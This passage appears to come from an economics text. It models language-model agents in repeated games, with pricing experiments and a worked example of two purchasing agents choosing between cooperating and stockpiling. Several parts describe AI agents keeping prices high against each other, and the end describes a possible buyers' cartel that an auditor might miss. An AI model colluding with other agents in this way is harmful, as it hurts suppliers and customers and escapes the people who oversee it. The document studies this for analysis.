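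Fish and colleagues found that telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. The instruction did not specify how strong the preference should be, so even a rational agent might have changed its prices little.

An agent's dispositions are hard to measure because they depend on how its owner sets it up, which a test of the model alone would miss. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every period could keep prices high when they faced each other. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose how likely they were to charge each of several prices. These agents moved towards the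 competitive price when they faced each other.

Modellers cannot simply borrow types from experiments on people either. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning algorithms, simple programs that learn by trial and error. Under the standard settings, the algorithms cooperated less than people in all twelve versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Unless their partners kept changing, the algorithms also hardly ever used trigger strategies, which are common among people.

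### Two purchasing agents, ten months

A modeller can find out how much the assumption of exact rationality matters by relaxing it in several ways and comparing the results. Suppose two companies' purchasing agents, A and B, order the same scarce part once a month for ten months. Each can cooperate by ordering only what its company needs, or defect by ordering extra to stockpile. The monthly payoffs are the same as in the running example. A orders first each month, and B sees A's order before placing its own.

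If both agents are exactly rational, know when the interaction will end and have no doubts, they stockpile every month and each earn 0. They would have earned 20 each if they had ordered only what they needed.

At least three of the 25 models in Affonso's experiment usually cooperated even in the last round. If we treat those three as pure conditional cooperators, and B is equally likely to run on any of the 25, then B has a 12% chance of being a conditional cooperator. Both agents then cooperate with certainty for the first eight months, by the cut-off rule for games in which one player moves second. In month 9, A still cooperates, and B does so with an overall probability of 0.36. A rational B expects to earn 19 in total, and A expects about 16.

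The 12% is a rough figure, since companies do not choose models at random, but the result does not depend heavily on it. Cooperation is certain for five months if the share is 1%, and for nine months if it is 40%, roughly the share that Mao and colleagues found among people.

Agents with no doubts about each other can cooperate if they accept slightly less than the best payoff. B gains 1 by stockpiling in month 10, which averages 0.1 per month over the whole game. If B ignores gains of that size, the agents can cooperate for all ten months. But if B averages the gain over only the months that remain, the same tolerance allows cooperation in the first month at most.

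Finally, suppose the agents are exactly rational again, but every ten-month contract has a 5% chance of renewal, with no limit on the number of renewals. If B stockpiles in month 10, it gains 1 but risks losing 20 in the next contract and more in any later ones. A 5% chance of that loss is enough to deter B, so cooperation throughout is an equilibrium. The lowest chance of renewal that sustains this equilibrium is 1 in 21.

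| Assumption | Months in which both cooperate | Can both defect throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rationality and a known end | 0 | Yes, this is the only outcome |
| 1% conditional cooperators | At least 5 | No |
| 12% conditional cooperators | At least 8 | No |
| 40% conditional cooperators | At least 9 | No |
| Tolerance of 0.1 per month over the whole game | 0 to 10 | Yes |
| Tolerance of 0.1 per month over the remaining months | 0 or 1 | Yes |
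| 5% chance of renewal | 0 to 10 | Yes |

The rows for tolerance assume that the agents do not randomize. The rows for conditional cooperators depend on the order of moves. If both agents ordered at the same time, the tit-for-tat theorem would guarantee nothing in so short a game, even with a share of 12%.

Language models may also respond to an uncertain ending for reasons the calculation leaves out. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested small models in a game where players pay into a common fund. The models contributed more when the ending was uncertain than when it was known, but they did not cut their contributions in an announced last round. This suggests that they responded to the description of the game without reasoning backward from its end.

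The possible outcomes therefore range from no cooperation to ten months of it, and the exact model predicts none. To rely on that prediction, a modeller needs evidence that conditional cooperators are rarer than 1 in 59,049, that the agents would not overlook a gain of 0.1 per month, and that renewal is very unlikely. The companies can settle renewal in the contract, but hardly anyone could show that conditional cooperators are that rare.

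A company that programmed agent A to follow the exact model would give up about 16 in the case with 12% conditional cooperators. The same calculation applies if "cooperating" means both agents hold down the price they offer the supplier. An auditor who relied on the exact model would then see no risk of a buyers' cartel, even though the two agents might keep one going for eight of the ten months.
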